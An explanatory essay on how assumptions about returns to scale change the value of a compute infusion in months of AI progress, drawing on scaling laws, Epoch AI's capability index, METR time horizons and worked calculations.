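# How assumptions about returns to scale change what extra compute is worth in months of AI progress

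## How extra compute is converted into months of progress

AI developers make their models more capable partly by using more computing power ("compute") and partly by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Chips are expensive and scarce, so developers differ widely in how much compute they have. Occasionally one developer's supply rises suddenly, for example when a large data centre opens or a government lifts an export restriction. Such a rise is a compute infusion, and its size is a factor m, where m = 10 means the developer has ten times as much compute as before.

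Analysts often state the value of extra compute in months of progress. This is the time the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date, would take to make the same gain in capability that the extra compute allows. The figure equals the gain from the extra compute alone divided by the frontier's monthly gain from all sources, including better methods and data. Two analysts who disagree about the number of months may disagree about either of these gains.

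### Compute, loss and effective compute

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Training a large modern model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute varies by so many powers of ten between training runs that ratios are more useful than differences. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal steps, so a doubling from 10²⁰ FLOP is the same step as a doubling from 10²⁵. In natural logarithms (ln), a doubling is a step of 0.69, and a tenfold increase, or order of magnitude, is a step of 2.30.

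The logarithm also suits the way models respond to compute. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and in many experiments loss has fallen along a regular curve as training compute F rises:

L = L₀ + A × F^(−α)

Researchers call this a scaling law. L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, the reducible loss, shrinks by a constant proportion each time compute grows by a constant factor. If α were 0.05, to take an illustrative value, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase would remove 11% of what was left. The law does not predict what a model can do, though. A model that predicts text slightly better may or may not solve a problem that its predecessor failed.

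In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it according to a reward. Inference is the use of the finished model, which also takes compute, especially when the model reasons at length before it answers. A developer with new chips can use them for any of these, or for experiments that look for better methods. The simplest conversions leave out this choice and assume that an infusion of compute multiplies training compute by m, with methods unchanged.

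Methods at the frontier change quickly. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, so a developer that triples its efficiency and doubles its training compute has six times the effective compute.

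That is enough for a first conversion. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows by the same factor every year, and let g be the natural logarithm of that factor. After t years the frontier's effective compute is e^(gt) times as large. An infusion multiplies the developer's effective compute by m at once, and the frontier needs ln(m)/g years to grow by the same factor. In months:

months = 12 × ln(m) / g

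Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the yearly factor at about 15, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, in a note to *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, his essay about what AI could do once it has automated AI research. This makes g equal to ln 15, or 2.7, so a doubling of compute is worth 3.1 months and a tenfold increase is worth 10.2 months. Greenblatt mentions the figure in passing and does not derive it.

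One can also calculate g from its two parts, growth in training compute and improvement in software. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year over the long run. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the combined growth is 27-fold a year. Then g, the natural log of 27, is 3.3, and a tenfold increase in compute is worth 8.4 months.

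The estimate of software progress is the weak part of this conversion. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and says that the guess might change from one day to the next. Combined with the same 4.5-fold annual growth in compute, the best guess makes a tenfold infusion of compute worth 7.3 months. Twofold software progress would make it worth 12.6 months, and fiftyfold would make it worth 5.1. This range, a factor of about two and a half, reflects uncertainty about software progress alone and doesn't include disagreement about how capability responds to compute.

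### The capability index

The effective-compute formula doesn't include a measure of what models can do, so checking it against real capabilities requires a scale that covers a wider range of ability than any single benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. It separates models only when they score somewhere in the middle, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%, even when their abilities differ.

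Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joined many benchmarks into one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s. The expected score is

score = σ(s × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with steepness 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model three units above it scores 95%. Above that, more capability barely raises the score.

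The researchers then searched for the values of C, D and s that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model with scores on both an easy test and a hard one links the two, so other models can be compared through that link even if they have no test in common. The data don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its steepness to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 is at 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting is at 2.65.

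The fit used neither release dates nor training compute, yet the frontier rises in roughly a straight line over time. This supports the index, because converting to months requires a constant yearly pace. However, a single number hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than their index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

Epoch AI maintains an up-to-date public version of the index on a different scale. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, while the paper gives them 1.81 and 2.65. Twenty ECI points therefore correspond to 0.84 units on the paper's scale, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. Converting at this ratio gives 125 for GPT-4 and 137 for GPT-4.5, close to the 126 and 138 that Epoch AI lists.

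### The time horizon

The other common measure is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates this. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

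GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 worked. Its success rate on tasks of about that length was roughly 50% overall but varied widely between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The two yardsticks largely agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon and found

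time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that the index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 the formula gives three hours, somewhat over METR's measurement. It also implies that the horizon doubles with every 0.19 index units, or about 4.5 ECI points, which fits Epoch AI's own rule of thumb of five points to a doubling.

The time horizon is a flawed measure of pace because equal proportional gains in it can differ greatly in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both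 are tenfold gains. As a result, a trend line through the short tasks overstates how fast the frontier advanced.

Long tasks pose a different problem, because few people have done them under timed conditions. When METR (2026) extended its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. By May it was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Conversions to months depend on the trend in horizons, which is less sensitive to errors in human times than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited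 stronger people for the harder tasks, which the post could not test.

### From index points to months

With an index in hand, one can measure the gain from an infusion directly. Let k be the slope, the number of index units a model gains for each unit of ln(training compute) when methods stay the same. Ho and colleagues put it between 0.12 and 0.20, depending on the family of models. An infusion of size m then raises capability by k × ln(m). If the frontier rises by r index units a year,

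months = 12 × k × ln(m) / r

This index formula and the effective-compute formula give the same result if capability depends only on effective compute and rises by k for each unit of its natural logarithm. The frontier's ln(effective compute) grows by g a year, so its capability grows by r = k × g a year. Substituting this into the index formula cancels k and leaves 12 × ln(m) / g, which is the effective-compute formula. For example, if k = 0.2 and g = 2.75, then r = 0.55, and both formulas make a tenfold increase in compute worth about ten months.

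The estimates in the "Rosetta Stone" paper come close to meeting the condition. They show the frontier rising by 0.55 units a year. Better methods at fixed compute account for about 0.30 of that, and growth in training compute accounts for the remaining 0.25. At the paper's average slope of 0.168, compute would have to grow about 4.5 times a year to produce that 0.25, which is within Epoch AI's range of four to five. This is a weaker check than it looks, because the 0.30 depends on the same uncertain slope.

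The condition fails when frontier models improve through something that effective training compute doesn't count. The obvious candidate is longer reasoning at inference, which raises a model's benchmark scores and therefore r. A slope estimated from older models that answered at once doesn't include that gain, so r exceeds k × g, and the index formula gives fewer months than the effective-compute formula for the same infusion. Using the index formula for a recent year therefore requires a slope and a pace that cover the same sources of progress.

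The slope and the pace also need to be on the same scale. It is easy to combine a slope in index units with a pace in ECI points by mistake because both scales are called a capability index. With a slope of k = 0.2 index units and a pace of r = 14 ECI points a year, a tenfold increase in compute appears to be worth 12 days of progress. Converting the slope to 4.8 ECI points gives 9.4 months.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature, so there is no sound basis for calling one gain large and another small. This problem affects conversion to months less than most uses of the index, because the conversion divides the gain from extra compute by the frontier's yearly gain. If the scale stretches some region of capability, it stretches both gains alike and the ratio stays the same.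 This no longer holds when the slope of capability against compute is measured on weak models and the frontier's pace on strong ones, and published slopes do come mostly from older, weaker models.

### How fast the frontier moves

Estimates of the pace differ mainly because they cover different periods.

| Yardstick | Period | Pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | whole record to late 2025 | 0.55 units a year (0.45 to 0.67) | Ho and colleagues |
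| Capability index | before April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | Ho and colleagues |
| Capability index | after April 2024 | 0.69 units a year | Ho and colleagues |
| ECI, non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points a year | Epoch AI |
| ECI, reasoning models | since September 2024 | 14 points a year | Epoch AI |

The headline figure of 0.55 averages a slow period and a fast one. The paper's rates for the two periods are about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. Epoch AI, working directly with the ECI, found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. Estimates of what extra compute is worth in 2025 or 2026 should use the faster rate. Using 0.69 instead of 0.55 cuts every estimate in months by a fifth.

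The speed-up came at about the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two straight lines fit best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and RL is easiest to apply. Frontier progress may well be slower in other kinds of work, in which case the same infusion of compute would be worth more months there.

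Time horizons show a similar break. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. More recent accounts, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), put the doubling time at four months. That article covers METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results on public models and adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models did badly on work that called for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

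The newest ECI scores are above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A line rising 14 points a year from the first reasoning model, which scored 137 in September 2024, reaches only about 167 by that date, so Fable 5.2 was about six months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI had just changed its statistical method, but that moved scores by only about a point on average. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart rightly treat Fable 5.2's score as a single data point.

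Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that the pace of progress has changed again. METR had access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the factor of two.

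Slower growth in the supply of chips pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The compute used in the largest training runs can grow at a different rate, but it cannot outgrow the chip supply for long. If frontier training compute also slowed to 2.5-fold a year while efficiency kept improving sixfold, g would fall from 3.3 to 2.7, and a tenfold increase in compute would be worth 10.2 months of progress instead of 8.4.

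The same gain from extra compute can therefore be worth a different number of months, depending on the pace of progress. Ten ECI points were worth 20 months at the pace of the non-reasoning models, but are worth between eight and nine months at 14 points a year. If the frontier as a whole now moves at twice that speed, they are worth a little over four months.

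## The view that capability rises smoothly with the logarithm of compute

On the simplest account of what extra compute gains, every doubling of training compute adds the same amount of capability, however much compute the developer had before. On the capability index, models that share the same methods then lie on a straight line:

C = k × ln(F) + b

As before, C is capability, F is training compute and k is the slope. The constant b is the quality of the methods, so better methods raise the whole line without changing its slope. Multiplying compute by m adds k × ln(m) to capability, whatever the starting value of F. A developer that goes from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP therefore gains as much as one that goes from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and at a given frontier pace both gains are worth the same number of months.

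Returns still diminish in the everyday sense, because the larger developer needs a hundred times as much additional compute to make the same gain. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) calls the scaling law for loss a ratio law because it relates proportional changes in compute to changes in loss. Lu also points out that the law has held through many changes in how developers build and run models, including new architectures and less precise arithmetic.

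Under a ratio law for loss, the logarithm of the reducible loss falls by the same amount each time compute doubles. Capability would rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute if each of these equal drops raised it by the same amount. That isn't guaranteed, so the case for a straight line depends on measurements of capability itself.

### Slopes within model families

Comparing models from different years is a poor way to measure k, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models within families, which are sets of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same algorithms and data. Three families had enough data, each with four models from Meta's openly released Llama series. The slope was 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. At that slope, doubling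 compute adds 0.12 index units, and a tenfold increase adds 0.39, about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Llama 3.1's low slope of 0.12 implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell about twentyfold a year, compared with four- to fivefold for the other two families. The estimated fall is larger because if compute contributed less to capability, better methods must have contributed more. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, could have caused the low slope by making the small models more capable, but as far as the researchers know, Meta did not do this with Llama 3.1.

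A comment on the post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* describes the largest Llama 3.1 model as using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. This could explain a low slope only if the largest model was less efficient than the smaller ones. If the whole family were equally inefficient, b would be lower but the slope k would not change.

Other ways of estimating the slope give values on both sides of the average. Adding distilled models to the data brings in a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15. A single line through every model whose training compute is known has a slope of 0.22, which Ho and colleagues consider too high because it includes some of the gains from better methods. Their regression on both compute and release date implies a slope of about 0.12, although compute and methods improved so closely together that the regression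 can hardly separate their effects.

The fit used no data on compute, so the index does not guarantee a straight line. But the line's straightness does depend on the index's assumption that benchmark scores follow an S-curve in capability. If that assumption and the straight line are both right, scores should also follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, which researchers can test without the index.

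*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on thousands of openly available models and six benchmarks. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. S-curves described these upper limits about as well as a more flexible curve, and were slightly better calibrated on models from the following months. The paper also evaluates about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026, including newer families such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to models from one period remained accurate in the next. On hard mathematics problems, the attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising, as one would expect if b was improving there.

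This supports the smooth view for models newer than Ho and colleagues' families, with two reservations. First, an S-curve flattens at the top even if the underlying capability keeps rising, so the test cannot rule out a ceiling on capability. Second, the regularity describes the best models at each level of compute. Among models straight out of pretraining, Zhang and colleagues often found larger ones scoring below smaller ones. Extra compute raises what a developer can achieve, but a developer with poor methods may not achieve it.

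### The argument from steady growth

A second test uses the time horizon, which has a natural unit, minutes of human work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the observation that the time horizon and the compute developers used for research and training each grew at a roughly constant rate from 2019 to 2025.

Suppose the horizon depends only on effective compute, and let ε be its elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

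growth of horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Whitfill and colleagues assume that better methods come from experiments and that compute limits experiments. Even if ideas get harder to find, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at a fixed proportion of the growth rate of compute. If compute grows steadily, effective compute therefore does too. The horizon also grew at a constant rate, so ε, the returns to effective compute, must have stayed the same while effective compute rose by many orders of magnitude. Had returns been falling, the horizon's growth would have slowed despite steady growth in compute.

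If the elasticity is constant, the horizon is a power law in effective compute. Multiplying effective compute by m multiplies the horizon by m^ε, whatever the starting level. The logarithm of the horizon is again a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. For most models they inferred the horizon from benchmark scores, and they also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted lines to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all shared one slope. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels did not (R² = 0.906).

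The points levelled off somewhat at the top, which Whitfill and colleagues suggest is because Meta trained the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same text. A developer gets the most from its compute by balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, and this was far more text than is efficient for the smallest model. Moving up to the middle model therefore improves efficiency as well as adding compute, while moving up to the largest improves efficiency less. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each model's loss and calculated the least compute that could have reached it. Against this adjusted compute, the points lay closer to a line, with an R² of 0.949 and an elasticity of about 0.454.

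With that elasticity, doubling compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 2.8. But the adjustment doesn't explain Llama 3.1's low slope. It reduces the compute of the smallest models most, which widens the range of compute across the family and makes the overall slope even lower.

Whitfill and colleagues mainly use their model to forecast how a slowdown in compute growth would affect time horizons. If the growth of compute halves, the growth of the time horizon halves too, or falls by about 45% if human researchers also contribute to better methods. They applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, which grows more slowly towards the end of the decade. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter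 today and more of its growth would happen during the slowdown. Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling time used to calculate these dates, so the dates are probably too late.

### What a tenfold infusion is worth

The figures in this table are new calculations from the published estimates, since neither team worked out the value of a compute infusion. They assume that a developer trains a model with ten times the compute and unchanged methods.

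| Yardstick | Gain from ten times the compute | Pace of the frontier | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 0.39 units (k = 0.168) | 0.55 units a year | 8.4 |
| Time horizon, longer trend | 1.5 doublings (elasticity 0.454) | one doubling in 7 months | 10.6 |
| Time horizon, recent trend | 1.5 doublings (elasticity 0.454) | one doubling in 4 months | 6.0 |
| Effective compute | 1 order of magnitude | 1.2 orders of magnitude a year (15-fold) | 10.2 |

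The first row ranges from 6.0 months at Llama 3.1's slope to 10.0 months at Llama 2's. Since only m matters, the values for other increases in compute can be calculated by proportion. On the index, a doubling is worth 2.5 months and a hundredfold increase 17 months.

The two time-horizon rows differ entirely because of the pace of the frontier. The index gives 8.4 months rather than the recent trend's 6.0 almost entirely because its slope is steeper. Its pace of 0.55 index units a year corresponds to a doubling of the horizon about every four months, which is nearly the same as the recent trend's pace. But Ho and colleagues' formula for converting index units into time horizons turns a slope of 0.168 into an elasticity of 0.62, well above 0.454. Most of that difference comes from the choice of model families. The same formula gives 0.44 for Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for Qwen 2.5, so the two papers'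 estimates roughly agree for the families they share. The two older Llama families pull the index average up.

At the index's faster pace since April 2024, the estimate of 8.4 months falls to 6.7. Small changes in measurement also matter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR revised its task set in January 2026. With the elasticity at 0.454, that revision alone cuts the value of a tenfold infusion of compute from 5.4 months to 4.4.

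These low figures compare a slope from older models with the pace of reasoning models, so they leave out what a developer could gain by spending extra compute on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. On the smooth view, eight to ten months is a fair baseline for a developer in 2024. The same method gives roughly four to eight months for a developer in 2026, though the true value on this view could be higher.

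The table also leaves out the effect of extra compute on research. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a developer that keeps its tenfold compute can run ten times as many experiments, which lead to better methods over the following months and years. They found that OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models had grown at nearly the same rate. If the model is right, a lasting tenfold rise in all of a developer's research and training compute would eventually make its models' time horizon about ten times longer, which equals 23 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months. The larger training run alone accounts for 10.6 of those months. The rest depends on the assumption that only compute limits research, so 23 months is best taken as an upper bound.

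### The newest estimate of the slope

The most recent estimate, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), is steeper, at about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute would then add 15 points, worth 12.8 months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The average slope within the Llama families is about 4 ECI points, which would make the same increase in compute worth 7.9 months.

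The higher number is probably an overestimate, because it comes from a regression across models from different years and so has the same bias as the 0.22 that Ho and colleagues found this way. A rough check supports this. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At 6.5 points per unit, this growth would add 10.5 points a year, leaving only 3.5 of the 14 points for better methods. Software progress would then be about 1.7-fold a year, which is below the twofold to fiftyfold range in Epoch AI's essay. With a slope of 4 points, the same calculation gives between six- and sevenfold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' own estimate.

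A slope estimated within a family of 2025 or 2026 models would be more informative, but estimating it would require knowing the training compute of several models made with the same methods. Cunningham and colleagues note that such data have been scarce since 2024 and ask developers to publish them.

### How far the line can be trusted

The most obvious weakness is that the slopes come from only four model families, all released in 2023 and 2024. The largest model among them, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, so giving a developer at that level ten times as much compute would mean extending the line to more than a hundred times the compute of its last data point. Defenders of the smooth view can answer that the relation has already held over a longer range. Cunningham and colleagues describe the relation between capability and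 compute as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, and their best guess is that the slope is roughly constant. They also want estimates from after 2024, which could reveal a bend.

Whitfill and colleagues are more cautious, calling their own test broadly consistent with a constant elasticity but not decisive, because it rests on two families and the adjusted points still curve slightly. A version of their model in which the elasticity falls as compute grows fits a little better. The correction for the balance between text and model size is a good explanation for part of the levelling-off, but the researchers looked for it after seeing the curve.

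Their argument from steady growth now looks weaker. It requires the time horizon and compute both to have grown at constant rates, but the horizon has been doubling much faster since 2024, while training compute has kept roughly to its old trend. Within the model, either the elasticity has risen or something other than training compute has been adding to the horizon. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* favours the second explanation. It treats the speed-up as a temporary result of developers expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute. Late in 2026 the doubling time was still about four months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. If the post is right, the straight-line relationship still holds for ordinary training, but the steady trend of 2019 to 2025 is no longer good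 evidence for it.

The measured slopes are also a limited guide to current models. Developers made the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families mainly by pretraining, but frontier developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Lu expects similar regularities in reinforcement learning and inference, but concedes that researchers haven't agreed on their mathematical form. Developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so the assumption that each doubling of its compute brings a constant gain is still mostly an extrapolation from pretraining.

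## The view that returns to compute saturate

People who say that returns to compute are running out may mean that each further gain takes far more money and chips than the last, that each doubling of compute adds less capability than the one before, or that capability has a ceiling. A straight line on the capability index implies the first claim but rules out the second. Even if gains per doubling did shrink, capability would not necessarily have a ceiling. If successive doublings added 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a point and so on, the total would grow without limit, but if they added 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it would never exceed 2.

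### Rising costs along a straight line

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that steady gains in AI require exponentially more compute. He starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy on a mathematics contest rises in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take this kind of exponential growth as a sign of brute force. GPT-3 took about 70 times the training compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Ord remarks that in any other field, people would expect to notice an improvement after putting in 70 times the resources.

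Ord notes that in OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. The exponent was 0.05, so compute has to double twenty times for the loss to halve, and 2²⁰ is about a million. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, by about a factor of three a year on the estimate Ord uses, but they do not change the exponent.

How sharply returns appear to diminish depends on the measure used. With the elasticity of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, compute has to rise only 4.6-fold for the time horizon to double. Ord acknowledges that real-world value may grow much faster with compute than the technical measures do, and uses this to help explain why developers kept scaling. In Ord's account, they could spend thousands of times more than anyone had spent on a machine-learning experiment, and a system that could replace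 much of human labour would repay even that.

None of this changes what an infusion of compute is worth in months, because the smooth view already assumes logarithmic returns. But the price of a month rises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million and forecasts that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If the price of compute stays the same and a tenfold increase is worth 8.4 months, a developer that goes from a $50 million run to a $500 million run would pay about $54 million for each month it gains. Going from $500 million to $5 billion would cost about $540 million a month.

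Cost could still affect the conversion indirectly, by slowing progress at the frontier. According to the report, companies may cut investment sharply if revenue disappoints, and progress would then depend more on better methods. On Ho and colleagues' figures, better methods alone raise the frontier by about 0.30 index units a year. If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at that rate, a developer that still got ten times the compute would gain 15.5 months instead of 8.4. That rate is a generous assumption, because developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

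### A smaller gain from each doubling

The best direct evidence that the gain per doubling falls comes from the same paper that argues for a constant elasticity. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve to the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 data:

log(time horizon) = constant + β × (F^ρ − 1) / ρ

F is training compute, adjusted as before for the balance between text and model size. The elasticity is now β × F^ρ, so it changes by the same proportion each time compute rises tenfold. As ρ approaches zero, the curve becomes the straight line of the main model. The estimated ρ is negative, which means the elasticity falls as compute grows. R² rose from 0.949 to 0.972.

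The variation left unexplained by the curve fell from 5.1% to 2.8%, a large improvement for one extra parameter. But the 30 data points come from repeated tests of the same few models, so one unusual model could change the shape of the whole curve. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence weak.

If ρ is negative, a curve of this form also has a ceiling, although the researchers fitted it to describe falling returns. As compute grows, F^ρ shrinks towards zero and the logarithm of the horizon approaches a fixed value. If, for illustration, ρ is −0.1 and the elasticity at today's compute is 0.454, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon 2.5-fold, slightly less than the 2.8-fold that a constant elasticity would give. But no amount of compute could lengthen it more than about 94-fold. Data that cover four orders of magnitude can hardly test a limit so far away.

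Falling returns matter more for long forecasts. Under OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute growth, the first AI with a one-week time horizon is delayed by two years in the straight-line model and seven years in the curved one, even though Whitfill and colleagues adjusted the curved model to reproduce growth from 2018 to 2025. When returns fall, a developer needs more orders of magnitude of compute to reach a one-week horizon, and each one takes longer to add during a slowdown. The researchers therefore treat their main estimates of delay as lower bounds if returns fall.

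Some of the apparent bend could come from how time horizons are measured. In their refit of METR's data, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. If a family of models improved evenly, its horizon would rise quickly through that range and then seem to slow down, even though its returns to compute had not changed. A family whose largest models had only just entered the range would seem to speed up, which could hide a real fall in returns. Most of Whitfill and colleagues' horizons are also inferred from benchmark scores, which could be another source of curvature.

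### A worked example of a falling slope

An invented case gives a sense of how much a falling slope could matter. Suppose that a developer's slope k is 0.168 index units at its present compute, the average in Ho and colleagues' Llama families. As compute rises tenfold, k falls in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, to 0.084. The frontier continues to rise by 0.55 units a year. The gain is the average slope multiplied by ln 10:

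gain = (0.168 + 0.084) / 2 × 2.30 = 0.29 units

months = 12 × 0.29 / 0.55 = 6.3

With a constant slope, the same infusion is worth 8.4 months, so halving the slope along the way removes a quarter of the value. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a fall of this size. The calculation also assumes that the frontier's pace stays fixed. A falling slope might slow the frontier too, which would make the infusion worth more months than calculated here.

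Saturation reduces the value of large increases in compute more than small ones. A doubling is worth 2.3 months instead of 2.5, a difference too small to detect given the uncertainty in k. But if the slope kept falling at the same rate, it would reach zero at a hundred times the starting compute. A hundredfold increase would then be worth 8.4 months, half the straight-line estimate, and compute beyond that would add nothing.

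### Ceilings on tests

The scaling law for loss includes a floor, the irreducible loss L₀. Lu shows that as a target loss L approaches this floor, the compute needed to reach it grows in proportion to (L − L₀)^(−1/α). If the floor were 2, cutting the loss from 2.5 to 2.25 would take the same multiple of compute as cutting it from 3 to 2.5, although the reduction is half as large. But the floor is a limit on predicting text, and a model near it could still get better at solving problems, for example through reinforcement learning.

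Evidence of a ceiling on what models can do comes mostly from benchmark scores. The largest study is the one by Zhang and colleagues, who used two generations of a public leaderboard for open models. Most entries were versions of a base model that someone had trained further, and the researchers counted only the base model's pretraining compute. The S-curve that marks off the top 2% of models on each benchmark is

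attainable score = y₀ + H × σ(a + c × log₁₀ F)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the capability index, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and y₀ + H is the ceiling, which may be below 100%. Researchers have also fitted curves with a ceiling to reinforcement learning. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the attainable score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects, and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

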